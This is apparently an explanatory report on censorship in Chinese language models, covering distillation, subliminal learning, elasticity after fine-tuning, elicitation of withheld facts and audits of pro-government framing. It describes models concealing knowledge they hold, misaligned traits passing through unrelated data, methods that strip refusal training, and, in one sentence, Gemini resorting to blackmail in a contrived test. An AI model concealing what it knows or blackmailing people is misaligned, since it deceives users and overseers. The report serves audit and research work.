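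*An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct* (Willison, 2024) offers an older, more informal hint, relayed from a weekend of testing by Leonard Lin. Lin found that some Dolphin models, which other developers had trained from Qwen 2, seemed to have few or none of Qwen 2's political problems. But if those developers started from Alibaba's base model, Dolphin never went through Alibaba's refusal training. In that case, the test would show where the refusals came from, but not how easily further training removes them.

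A modified model can also keep behaviours that nobody tested for. The company Hirundo asked a Qwen coding model to build the same web service for different clients, changing only the sentence that named the client. anoni.net reports that off-the-shelf attacks broke 70% of the apps built for an American defence contractor and 59% of those built for a Chinese one. Hirundo then trained the model to drop its political censorship, and the share of answers with censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6% to 4.0% on the company's own test. The three main security gaps were no longer statistically significant, but a different comparison still showed a significant gap for the American contractor. Hirundo sells this kind of repair, tested one model on one task and can't tell whether anyone intended the gap. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a low refusal rate as proof that a model's political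 bias is gone.

### The pull of pretraining

A company that retrains a model may undo some of the previous company's retraining. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji et al., 2024) argues that fine-tuned models tend to drift back towards what they learned in pretraining, a property it calls elasticity.

They treat a language model as a way of compressing text. If a model gives the next token a probability p, a computer can store that token in about −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 takes three. The better a model has learned a body of text, the fewer bits the text takes.

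Suppose a developer trains a model on a huge pretraining set D₁ and a small post-training set D₂, and then someone trains it a little on something else. The model's compression of both sets changes. Ji and colleagues prove, for an idealised model, that the sizes of the two changes are roughly in inverse proportion to the sizes of the sets:

(change on D₂) / (change on D₁) ≈ |D₁| / |D₂|

With ten trillion tokens of pretraining and ten billion of post-training, the ratio is 1,000. They compare this to pulling on two springs joined end to end, where the weak spring stretches a lot and the stiff one hardly at all.

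The proof behind the 1,000 figure makes strong assumptions about how the data is structured and doesn't model the order or intensity of training, which matter a great deal in practice, so the figure isn't a forecast. But the researchers' experiments found an effect in the same direction. They trained models to write positive film reviews or safe answers, then trained them on a small amount of the opposite. Models that had received more of the positive or safe examples lost the behaviour faster at first, and the rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

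Elasticity helps people who want answers from a model that learned from ordinary text and then learned to refuse. If the model learned from a censored corpus, elasticity helps the censor, because the model drifts back to a censored state. The Psychological Defence Agency found that developers struggled to remove "information guidance" from Chinese models, which would make sense if some of that guidance came from pretraining.

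Elasticity also applies to the repairs, since Arete's new outlook was added by post-training to a model that had already learned from whatever Alibaba's corpus contained. If a bank later trains Arete to handle customer complaints, some of the old framing might return, most likely in Chinese. An easy test would be to train a modified model on unrelated work and ask it the political questions again.

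### How refusals spread to other models

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It's a way to copy a strong model's abilities with little compute, and the student can copy the teacher's refusals too.

DeepSeek made smaller versions of R1 by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. *R1dacted* (Naseh et al., 2025) collected questions that R1 censors and other models answer, and used them to compare R1 with these distilled versions. According to the summary in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026), the censorship carried over to the distilled models. Naseh and colleagues also added censorship to distillation data in several ways to see how far it would spread.

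The students built on Llama are better evidence of what distillation passes on than the ones built on Qwen. Alibaba works under the same rules as DeepSeek, so a Qwen student may have been censored before it was trained on R1's answers. Meta had no reason to make Llama evasive about Tiananmen, so if a Llama student refuses to discuss it, R1's answers are the likely cause.

A teacher model's refusals can make a student's training data more slanted even when the student's developer deletes them. Suppose a developer sends a teacher 1,000 questions about sensitive events in China, and the teacher refuses 600, gives the official account in 300 cases and answers accurately in 100. The developer reasonably deletes the refusals so that the student doesn't learn to refuse. The official account then makes up 75% of the remaining 400 answers, up from 30% of the original 1,000 responses. A later search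 of the data for refusals will find none.

How much the student loses depends on when it trains on this text. In post-training, the student still has whatever it learned from its own pretraining corpus, and the distilled answers mostly affect what it says. In pretraining, it may have no other source. If a developer used another company's censored model to rewrite web pages for pretraining, the way Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful ones, the resulting corpus would lack the events that the model won't write about. The censored model still has those facts, and a modest amount of training might bring them out. A student that started from random parameters and trained only on that corpus would never have learned them. The other company's refusal training would then have the same effect on the student as censoring its pretraining data, and teaching it the facts would take more training.

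### Traits in unrelated data

A developer might try to avoid this by taking only harmless material from the teacher, such as mathematics or computer code. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) showed that this doesn't always work. The researchers instructed a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on those numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the training. The same method passed on misaligned behaviour, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

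The transfer worked when the teacher and student had the same starting parameters, or nearly the same. Numbers generated by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected another GPT-4.1 nano but had no such effect on a Qwen model.

A toy model with two parameters, a and b, shows why the starting point matters. Both parameters start at 0. The model answers a number task with a + b, and b alone determines how much it likes owls. Training the teacher to like owls moves it to a = 1 and b = 2, so it now answers number tasks with 3. A student that also starts with both parameters at 0 and learns to answer 3 will raise them equally, because each contributes equally to the answer, and will end up with both at 1.5. Because its b has risen, the student now likes owls, although its training data contained only the number 3. In a student from another family, b might have nothing to do with owls, so learning to answer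 3 would not change its animal preferences.

Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If teacher and student share a starting point and the teacher has moved only slightly from it, one small step of imitation never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever text it imitates. The proof doesn't establish how much of a particular trait will transfer, so the owl experiment is still needed as evidence of that.

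For political censorship, this predicts that an American model could learn finance from DeepSeek without learning to deny massacres. The company CTGT tested this in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026), using DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to GPT-OSS, a family of open-weight models from OpenAI. To measure censorship, CTGT wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each matching a prompt about China with a close equivalent about somewhere else. One such pair was the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four language models scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores agreed closely with 96 scores given by people.

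On the 76 core political pairs, DeepSeek scored 45 points more censored on the Chinese prompt than on its match. Every student stayed within one point of the American model it started from, according to Gorlla's *Show HN* post on Hacker News (as cgorlla). In an example from *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026), both models were asked about detention camps for Uyghurs. DeepSeek answered that there was no evidence of them, while the student described "internment-type facilities".

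In CTGT's measurements, the censorship didn't carry over to the students at all, but some news coverage reported the opposite. *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI* ("Chinese censorship is leaking into American AI"), an August article by Staunstrup (2026) for the Swedish business site Realtid, presents the study as evidence that students inherit Chinese censorship, and only later adds that the censorship didn't always carry over fully.

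The experiment used unrelated data because it was testing for subliminal transfer, which requires such data. Several commenters on Hacker News missed this when they called the result obvious because a model can't learn about Tiananmen from bond prices. A better objection is that the test was easy to pass. The two models came from different families, so the theory predicted no transfer. The training was also small: one commenter quotes a passage from CTGT's write-up that lists 220 training prompts and 181 retained example answers. CTGT's result doesn't apply to a company that distils millions of answers on every subject, including politics, because that company's model is in the same position as DeepSeek's own students. It also doesn't apply to a company that builds directly on a Chinese model's parameters, as the coding company Cursor did with Moonshot's Kimi 2.5.

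cgorlla says that CTGT will next try a Chinese teacher with a student from a Chinese family such as Qwen. The riskiest case is probably more ordinary still. A developer trains a base model into a censored assistant, collects the assistant's answers on harmless subjects and uses them to train the next assistant from the same base. Here teacher and student do share a starting point, and removing every political example from the data might not be enough.

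Google DeepMind has seen something similar in its own models, though not with censorship. While studying why filtering post-training data so often fails, its researchers traced two odd habits of Gemini, confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the model that had written the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the habits, while dropping the prompts did not. The researchers list subliminal learning as one of seven possible explanations for why filtering fails and still don't know which features of the data are responsible. For a developer with a censored teacher, changing the teacher may work better than filtering its answers.

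### What it takes to undo each kind of censorship

Gaps left by source censorship are harder to fill than gaps left by filtering. A developer who filtered out a subject probably still has the deleted documents, or can collect them again. When a government has censored the source, the best accounts may never have been written in that language. Text from other languages can supply the facts, as GLM-Z1's accurate English answers about Tiananmen suggest, but it won't necessarily change how the model writes about protest in Chinese. To change that, a developer has to outweigh the official text already in the corpus. Waight and colleagues needed only a little scripted news to make Llama's answers more favourable to the Chinese government, but no experiment covered here has measured how much other text it would take to reverse the shift.

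| Method | What undoes it | Known cost | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering by the developer | Training on text that contains the missing facts, or supplying them in the prompt | In O'Brien's test, about 305 million tokens closed only part of the gap; removing single tokens raised the cost further | The cost for a famous event, which may be much lower |
| Censorship at the source | Text from outside the censored sources, and enough of it to outweigh the official account | Not measured | Whether enough such text exists in the same language, and whether the old slant returns after more training |
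| Refusal training, including narrative steering | Further training, sometimes on unrelated text, or a direct edit to the parameters | From no new text, by the makers' accounts, to about 350,000 examples | Whether the answers that return are accurate, and whether the model already knew them |

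## How to tell a refusal from missing knowledge

When Pan and Xu asked an unnamed Chinese language model about Liu Xiaobo, it answered that he was a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology and international politics. Liu was a Chinese writer who called for an end to one-party rule and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 while in a Chinese prison. The answer contained no apology and no official slogan.

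There are at least three possible explanations. The training data may have contained little or nothing about Liu, so the model made up a biography. The model may have learned who Liu was, and post-training then taught it to avoid the subject. Or it may have made an ordinary mistake unrelated to politics, as language models do about all sorts of people.

If the training data was missing, the model should also know little about closely related matters, such as who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010, and its false biographies should vary from one try to the next. If the model was trained to evade, correct facts should turn up now and then, and they may return after training on unrelated text. If the cause is ordinary error, the model should do just as badly on equally well-known people whom nobody censors.

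A single answer can't test these predictions, because a model that has learned a fact may state it only occasionally. If it does so with probability *q* on each try, the chance of seeing the fact at least once in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With *q* at 3%, ten tries give a 26% chance and a hundred tries give 95%.

### 145 questions about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu (*PNAS Nexus*, February 2026) put 145 questions to four Chinese and five American models, some in 2023 and the rest in 2025. For nearly every model they ran 100 conversations, asking each question once per conversation in random order. The questions covered events that censors had removed from Chinese social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and pages of Chinese Wikipedia that China had blocked individually before it blocked the whole site. Nearly all had the form "Please tell me about" a person, event, law or organisation.

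| Model | Refusals to Chinese prompts | Completely inaccurate answers |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | about 8% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | about 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | about 18% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | about 9% |
| American models | 0% to 2.8% | 6% to 10% (GPT models only) |

A "completely inaccurate" answer leaves out the key parts of the correct answer. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to mention that she is a journalist and that the authorities had arrested her. Pan and Xu found three patterns among these answers. Some disputed the question, like the reply that no official information in China identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others avoided the point, like an account of internet censorship that never mentioned the Great Firewall and praised the government for creating a "clean space". The rest were fabrications, like the answer about Liu.

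The difference in refusals is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference in accuracy is less consistent. In Pan and Xu's supplementary analysis, Ernie Bot was significantly less accurate than GPT-3.5, while BaiChuan and ChatGLM were not. BaiChuan's 8% may understate its errors because it refused so often. If that figure is a share of all its replies, including refusals, about a fifth of the answers it gave were completely wrong.

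Neither measure distinguishes a model that lacks knowledge from one that withholds it. Pan and Xu detected refusals by looking for short replies with phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot", but their list also included "I do not know". A model that truthfully said it had never heard of someone would therefore have counted as refusing. They acknowledge that completely inaccurate answers can come from either content filtering or sparse knowledge.

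### English prompts and less sensitive subjects

Pan and Xu used two comparisons to test whether something other than government rules could explain the results. For the first, they asked every model except Ernie Bot the same questions in English. If gaps or slants in Chinese text caused the refusals, the models should refuse more in Chinese. They did, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

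This makes it unlikely that the censored Chinese web explains everything, since English text covers most of these events in detail. It doesn't rule out filtering by the developer, who could have removed English accounts as well.

The second comparison used the 30 least sensitive of the 145 questions, on subjects such as Xi Jinping, the 1911 Revolution and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The Chinese models refused these much less often, and the gap between them and the American models shrank. Poor technology or general caution should have affected all the questions alike, so neither explains the refusals well.

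The comparison is much weaker evidence against missing data. Pan and Xu chose the 30 subjects partly by checking that Baidu, a censored search engine, had information about them. So the less sensitive subjects are also the ones the Chinese web covers best, and a model with gaps in its training data would do better on them too.

Release dates can also help distinguish a refusal from missing knowledge. The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, and it refused far less than the three later Chinese models. The Chinese web can't have changed enough in those months to explain the difference. But ChatGLM is only one model, and it also came out of a university, which could explain why it refused less.

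These results suggest that Chinese companies deliberately restrict what their models say, since a 60% refusal rate would be hard to explain otherwise. In one case outside the main test, DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because of a nearby rock inscription praising Mao. Mutianyu is one of China's best-known tourist sites, so DeepSeek almost certainly had data on it.

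A company can restrict a model by filtering its data, training it to refuse, or both. Pan and Xu say that their study doesn't establish what caused the differences and that training data may have contributed.

### Comparing the base model with the assistant

The most direct way to tell a refusal from missing knowledge is to test a model before and after post-training. If the base model completes a sentence about Liu Xiaobo correctly but the assistant gets him wrong, the facts were in the pretraining data and post-training interfered with the model's answers. If both versions get him wrong, the model probably never learned about him.

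*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) compares models' internal activity instead of their answers. Activity in the base and assistant versions of Qwen2.5 differed most on prompts about subjects that are sensitive in China. A pair of Llama 2 versions showed no such pattern, so the difference doesn't seem to be a normal result of training a base model to be an assistant.

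This is good evidence that Alibaba's post-training treated these subjects specially, but not that the base model had the facts. Rathi and Radford's filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions, and a comparison of internal activity would probably have shown a large change there too. Finding out whether the base model had the facts requires testing it on them.

That isn't always possible, because many companies release only the finished assistant. A base version may also have had some of the training that the comparison is supposed to exclude. O'Brien and colleagues, for instance, included instruction-following examples in the last part of pretraining, and a company could put approved answers there.

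### Comparing the reasoning with the answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps sometimes conflict with the answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, used these conflicts to audit DeepSeek-R1. They asked the model in Chinese to comment on 646 topics taken from an archive of articles that Chinese censors had deleted. They also included 20 topics unrelated to China.

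Twelve topics produced no reasoning and no answer. Four of these returned the error message "Content Exists Risk", and the other eight returned an empty reply. For the rest, Qiu and colleagues calculated a relevance score:

100 × (topic words in the answer) / (topic words in the reasoning)

If the reasoning contained four words from the topic and the answer contained two of them, the score was 50. For 72 topics, about 11%, the score was 0 because the answer contained none of the topic words from the reasoning. Most of these topics involved criticism of the government or calls for collective action. None of the 20 unrelated topics scored 0.

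The zeros are strong evidence of avoidance, but they don't show that the model knew anything about the topics, because the topic words were already in the question. A model with no knowledge of a protest could write "the user is asking about this protest" in its reasoning, then change the subject and still score 0. To show that the model was withholding knowledge, an auditor would have to find correct facts in its reasoning that were absent from both the question and the answer.

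A second comparison by Qiu and colleagues comes closer to this. They gave R1's reasoning to another model, DeepSeek-V3, and had it write the answer that seemed to follow. Compared with DeepSeek-V3's answers, R1's own more often lacked words such as "transparency", "fact" and "government", and more often used "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the *People's Daily*. However, the missing words also included "dimension" and "core", which suggests that part of the difference comes just from the models' writing styles.

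For topics in Chinese history, the two models' answers matched closely, even though about a quarter of those topics had triggered censorship. Qiu and colleagues think R1 may have strayed from the question in its reasoning as well as its answer. They can't tell whether a filter, the training data or both would be responsible. The method works worst when censored training data is the cause, since a model trained only on the official account will repeat it in both its reasoning and its answer.

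*R1dacted* found that R1 often skips its reasoning on sensitive questions and goes straight to a refusal or a stock statement praising China, so in those cases there is no reasoning to examine.

### The same model on different servers

R1 does this even when someone runs it on their own computer, so at least part of its censorship is in the model's parameters. *R1dacted* contrasts this with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, which answered sensitive questions when the researchers ran it locally but not on Alibaba's website. A filter on the website is the obvious explanation for this difference.

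Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, came across the same kind of difference while testing how well models read annual reports. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused 20 questions on Moonshot's own service but answered all 20 through a third party. The refusals can't have been due to missing knowledge, because each question came with extracts from the report. Six of the refused questions were about Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive.

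DeepSeek's models refused five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. The refusals gave the same "Content Exists Risk" message that Qiu and colleagues had seen, so a filter probably blocked those four topics in their audit too. Three other Chinese models refused no questions, but Spörer reached them only through third parties, so their makers' own services may still filter such questions.

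Two servers can respond differently because they run different versions of a model, even if neither has a filter. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) compared the full version of Perplexity's decensored model with a compressed copy that stores each parameter in eight bits. The compressed copy refused ten groups of topics that the full version discussed. An engineer at Perplexity confirmed that the company had been evaluating the full version but serving customers the compressed one, a problem it fixed in April 2025. Auditors therefore have to check that both servers run exactly the same version.

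A filter can hide an answer that has already reached the user's computer, as Ablove and colleagues saw with Qwen's reply about Xi Jinping. Such an answer may reveal what the model knows, but if the model searched the web first, the facts may have come from a web page. By the researchers' figures, about half of the answers that DeepSeek's filter blocked came after a web search.

None of this helps much with a model that is available only through its maker's service. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls the boundary between such a model and its filters "empirically opaque". Repeating the same questions can still give a hint about the filters. In Ablove's tests, when the filter acted on the question, four of the five services blocked the same questions every time. Filtering of answers was less consistent, and of the 349 questions with at least one blocked answer, only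 29 had their answers blocked in all five tries.

### Related facts, and facts in the question

A censor is unlikely to cover every fact connected with an event, so an auditor can ask about the neighbouring ones. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) describes a test with 31 facts on eight sensitive subjects, at up to four levels of provocation. The model doesn't have to answer anything. The researchers measure the probability it gives to a true statement and to several false ones, and take the difference between the logarithms:

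log P(true statement) − log P(false statement)

A positive score means that the model assigns a higher probability to the true statement than to a false alternative, and a negative score means the reverse. An eight-billion-parameter model scored +17.96 on the statement that the government sent soldiers against civilian protesters at Tiananmen Square, but −17.56 on the statement that censors in mainland China remove references to the massacre.

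Missing data can't easily explain the positive score, because the false alternatives included a patriotic celebration and a peaceful settlement. This model had evidently learned the central fact. The negative score may have arisen because post-training suppressed the more provocative statement, or because the model had read many accounts of 1989 but few descriptions of the censorship, which Chinese websites can hardly discuss.

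An auditor can also put the facts in the question. O'Brien's filtered models showed that missing data alone doesn't stop a model from using facts the user supplies. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measured how often 19 models comply with requests built around a given claim. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied for 96% of harmless claims but only 18% of 50 accurate claims critical of China. For ten of the models, the drop was under 10 points. *InfoOps Bench* attributes some of the refusals to filters run by the provider, but missing knowledge doesn't explain any of them, because the requests supplied the facts.

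*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested whether models misunderstand the requests they refuse. It asked models to label whether political requests might mobilise people, which is what Chinese censors worry about most. Three Chinese models together labelled a request as non-mobilising in 618 cases, and refused it anyway in 127 of them. The figure is provisional because the labels came from Chinese prompts and the refusals from English ones. A fourth model, Doubao, often wouldn't label the requests, so the test couldn't establish whether it had understood them.

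### Drawing out what a model withholds

The best evidence that a model knows a fact is that someone gets the model to state the fact without supplying the answer. Researchers first developed methods for this on models they had trained to keep a secret, such as the three model families in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). The researchers know exactly what the secret is, but an artificial secret may be easier to find than information that a company has trained a commercial model to withhold.

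In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used censored Chinese models instead. They generated 960 questions on 12 sensitive subjects, had the model Qwen3-32B answer each one five times, and kept the 100 questions it answered least accurately. They used ten of these to tune the methods and 90 to test them. To get a list of correct facts, they had GPT-4.1-mini answer every question 20 times, kept the facts that appeared at least three times, and checked them with a different model. This produced more than 1,500 facts.

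The three kinds of method that worked best were taking the model out of its usual chat format, filling the conversation with truthful answers on other subjects, and training the model on general examples of honesty. Honesty training produced the largest improvement, in a smaller Qwen3 model with eight billion parameters. Across ten answers per question, that model gave 26% of the facts before honesty training and 73% after.

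None of the training examples concerned the sensitive subjects, so the additional facts must have been in the model already. The researchers also checked that the examples weren't passing on knowledge from a Western model, and found that examples written by the censored models generally worked better. Even ordinary instruction training made the answers more truthful.

The first two methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Frank's smaller Qwen3.5 models never refused and repeated the Party's account almost every time. If they resemble Qwen3.5-397B, they have also learned an account other than the official one they give.

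Casademunt and colleagues also showed the censored models their own answers, presented as another model's work, and asked whether the answers were accurate. The censored models detected their own false answers almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini did. A model that had read only the official account would have had no basis for calling that account false.

No method removed every false answer, and it is unclear why the other 27% of the facts didn't come out. The model may never have learned them, it may still have been withholding them, or the question may not have called for them. These methods can therefore show that a model knows a fact, but not that it lacks one. A useful control would be to try them on a model that has never seen the subject, such as one of O'Brien's filtered models, and count how many facts it guesses correctly.

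Pan and Xu asked all 145 questions in each conversation, and Casademunt and colleagues found that even a series of unrelated exchanges makes a censored model more truthful. If the models could see the earlier questions and answers, Pan and Xu may have recorded fewer refusals than a user would get by asking a single question.

### A model that had never read about the modern world

A model whose gaps are known for certain helps show what missing data looks like. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained one from scratch on only Classical Chinese, the literary language Chinese authors used from antiquity until the early twentieth century. It has 318 million parameters and learned from 1.56 billion tokens of histories, poems, medical texts and religious works, with no post-training.

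The researchers gave it 92 openings about real historical events, 92 about invented events, and 92 that attached an invented detail to a real event. One of the invented openings has a Tang emperor send a general to conquer the Arab Empire. In one of the mixed ones, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination, as he really did, and then presents the art of flying. They measured the model's perplexity (a standard statistic, unrelated to the company), which is

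exp(mean of −log p over the tokens)

If a model gives every token a probability of 1/30, its perplexity is 30. A higher perplexity means the text was harder to predict.

| Opening | Average perplexity | Compared with real events |
|---|---|---|
| Real event | 31.3 | 1 |
| Invented event | 74.7 | 2.39 times |
| Real event with an invented detail | 132.8 | 4.24 times |

The model's internal numbers therefore distinguished real history from false history, even though it continued the invented stories as fluently as the real ones. When the researchers asked what the internet was, it wrote about manufacturing quotas in the style of a Qing dynasty official. It explained Bitcoin in terms of ritual jade.

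The model also used phrases of uncertainty less often in answers to unfamiliar questions (3.5%) than in answers to familiar ones (8.3%). Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model learning such phrases as a polite convention. In classical texts, an official often begins with "this foolish minister does not know" and then gives a detailed reply. The gap is only suggestive, because the researchers measured it at seven points in a single training run.

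They repeated the tests on seven English and Japanese models that also hadn't been through post-training. Perplexity separated real from invented history in all but the two smallest Japanese ones. None of the models expressed significantly more uncertainty about unfamiliar subjects.

Chen and colleagues say the Classical Chinese model knows that it doesn't know, but their evidence doesn't show this. High perplexity means that a sentence is unlikely given the model's training data, and a true but surprising sentence would also score high. All eight models are also small. Their practical conclusion is still sound. Without further training, a model with a gap in its data tends to invent an answer confidently rather than give none, as the filtered model did when it gave bullying as the cause of botulism.

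Companies can use post-training to teach a model to admit ignorance, but with mixed success. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) tested 14 current assistants on 3,000 questions they couldn't know the answers to, for example because the events happened after their training ended. The assistants varied widely in how well they handled these questions, and in four pairs of older and newer models, the newer one did slightly better. A current assistant that says it doesn't know may therefore be telling the truth. Yadav and colleagues count limited knowledge as one of several reasons for a refusal, and treat censorship as a narrower category.

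### Matching observations to explanations

The table compares what each explanation predicts. It includes filters outside the model because an auditor has to rule them out before drawing conclusions about training.

| Observation | Missing data | Trained evasion | Ordinary error | Outside filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An error message, or an answer that disappears | No | No | No | Expected |
| The same refusal or official phrase in most tries | Only if the data was one-sided or the model also learned to refuse | Expected | Unlikely | Possible |
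| Different inventions on each try | Expected | Possible | Expected | No |
| Correct details on some tries | Unlikely | Expected | Expected | Possible |
| The base version gives the facts | No | Expected | Possible | Possible |
| Harmless related facts are missing too | Expected | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely |
| Refusal even when the question supplies the facts | Unlikely | Expected | Unlikely | Expected |
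| Facts appear after training on unrelated text | No | Expected | Unlikely | Possible, if the new copy runs without the filter |
| Equally poor answers about uncensored people of similar fame | Unlikely | Unlikely | Expected | Unlikely |

More than one explanation can be true of the same model.

The answer that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist can't have come from an outside filter, because a filter blocks replies and doesn't write them. Deliberate training is also an unlikely source, since it usually produces a refusal or the government's version, and the Chinese government describes Liu as a criminal.

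The answer seems to have come from the wording of the question. Pan and Xu's prompt introduced Liu as a winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, and several of those prizes have gone to people who campaigned against nuclear weapons, some of them scientists. A model that didn't recognise the name could have got the science, the nuclear weapons and the international politics from the words "Nobel" and "Peace". It is harder to see why a model trained largely on Chinese would take Liu, a very common Chinese surname, for a Japanese one.

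Missing or very thin data is therefore the most likely explanation, but trained evasion could have contributed. Casademunt's models also invented falsehoods about subjects they had learned about.

Pan and Xu published their data, so anyone can check the same model's answers in other conversations. One of their questions is about Charter 08, the manifesto Liu helped write. If the model named him in its answer as an author, it had learned who he was. If it invented a new biography each time and showed no knowledge of the charter, it probably hadn't. Even then, its answers wouldn't show whether the company had filtered Liu out of the data or had collected its text from a web where censors had already removed him.

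## Auditing which values a model has absorbed

An auditor can check a model's answers to factual questions about Liu Xiaobo, but there is no answer key for whether a protest was justified. Saying that a model has absorbed pro-government values therefore involves three claims. The first is that its answers consistently favour the government. The second is that they do so compared with something the auditor can name, such as another model or a documented fact. The third is that the preference comes from training and not from an operator's hidden instruction, which could produce the same answers.

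Even consistency is hard to establish. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots*, an early comparison, found that the chatbots Qianwen and Baichuan sometimes changed their political stance when asked the same question again in the same language. More questions help. If a share *p* of a model's answers to *n* questions favours the government, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n)

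For a share of 60%, that is about 10 percentage points with 100 questions and 30 points with ten.

Ko asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan's status. DeepSeek Chat passed five in Chinese and one in English, and Ko suggests that Chinese companies may deliberately optimise their models to spread propaganda to foreigners. Ten questions are too few to support that. Even if DeepSeek Chat passed four questions only in Chinese and none only in English, four differences would all go the same way by chance one time in eight. Most larger studies have found the opposite, with answers more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

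### Judging the answers

Most auditors see only what a model writes. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes one of the broadest such audits, in which the testing company Vals AI put hundreds of open questions about China to Chinese, American and other models in five languages. The company scored each model's "pro-China lean" from −1 to +1. An answer counted as pro-China if it agreed with official positions, described the government in terms that a Western liberal democrat would find positive, or sided with government authority on a question of principle.

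The Chinese models varied widely. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3.8 Max are at the pro-China end of the published chart, but Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro is farther from that end than Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes" and cited the United Nations.

The lean also depended on the language and setting. Most models were more favourable to China in simplified Chinese than in English, and the gap was much larger for the Chinese models. Telling a model that it was working inside an American company generally made its answers less pro-China. So did running a Chinese model inside software for coding agents. Ozerov suspects that models use such cues to infer which perspective the user expects. If so, the audit partly measures what a model infers about its audience, and an auditor who reports one number for a model has to say which audience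 it applies to.

Refusals complicate the score further, and Vals AI lets readers choose how to count them. Suppose that a model refuses 60 of 100 questions, gives 25 pro-China answers and gives 15 critical ones. Its lean is

- (25 − 15) / 100 = 0.10 if a refusal counts as 0
- (25 − 15) / 40 = 0.25 if refusals are left out
- (85 − 15) / 100 = 0.70 if a refusal counts as +1.

None of these is wrong. A refusal withholds criticism, which suits the government, but doesn't endorse anything. The choice among them makes little difference for most of the recent Chinese models, because they rarely refuse and often endorse official positions instead. DeepSeek's latest model is the main exception.

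Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) ("Chinese AI sometimes answers with propaganda and sometimes prefers to refuse") describes a benchmark from the German company Aleph Alpha that counts balanced answers. It has 967 hand-picked questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square, Xinjiang and internet censorship. Six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers to between 17% and 41% of the questions. Otherwise, they repeated the official position, evaded or refused. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions.

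Claude Sonnet 5 gave balanced answers 70% of the time and Mistral Small 92%, but on the Vals AI chart, a larger Mistral model leans further towards China than Claude Opus 5.5 does. These results may not conflict, since they are for different models from the same two companies. But the two scales could also rank the same pair of models in opposite orders, because an answer that only condemns the Chinese government has no pro-China lean, but a judge might call it unbalanced.

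Both companies have a stake in the results. Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign AI" to governments and businesses as an alternative to foreign models, so it benefits if Chinese models look untrustworthy. Vals AI's stake is less direct, but it also offers its services to governments and presents its results as a way to help choose models. Aleph Alpha published its method and examples of the answers, so others can check whether its judge was fair, but readers can't correct as easily for the choice of questions.

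### When a model stops refusing

Frank's experiments suggested that newer Qwen models had moved from refusing to steering, but they used only 16 questions per model. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested the same idea in 21,708 trials on models that read images. They showed nine models 200 pictures related to sensitive subjects, asked for a description in Chinese or English, and added tests with altered pictures or no picture. Two language models judged separately whether each answer was a refusal and whether it advanced the government's account, which the researchers call state-aligned framing. One answer described the tanks on Chang'an Avenue in 1989 as a "military parade".

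| Model | Refusals | State-aligned framing | Median length of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% | 203 characters |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% | 328 characters |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% | 893 characters |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% | 806 characters |

Part of the increase may come from longer answers, which give a judge more sentences to object to. Length can't easily explain the last step, where the answers became slightly shorter but the framing rate still rose by more than half. The models also differ in size, and the last one differs in design, so the table doesn't prove that Alibaba changed its approach to censorship. It does show how misleading a count of refusals would be. A keyword search caught 73% of the refusals in the whole study but less than 5% of the state-aligned answers.

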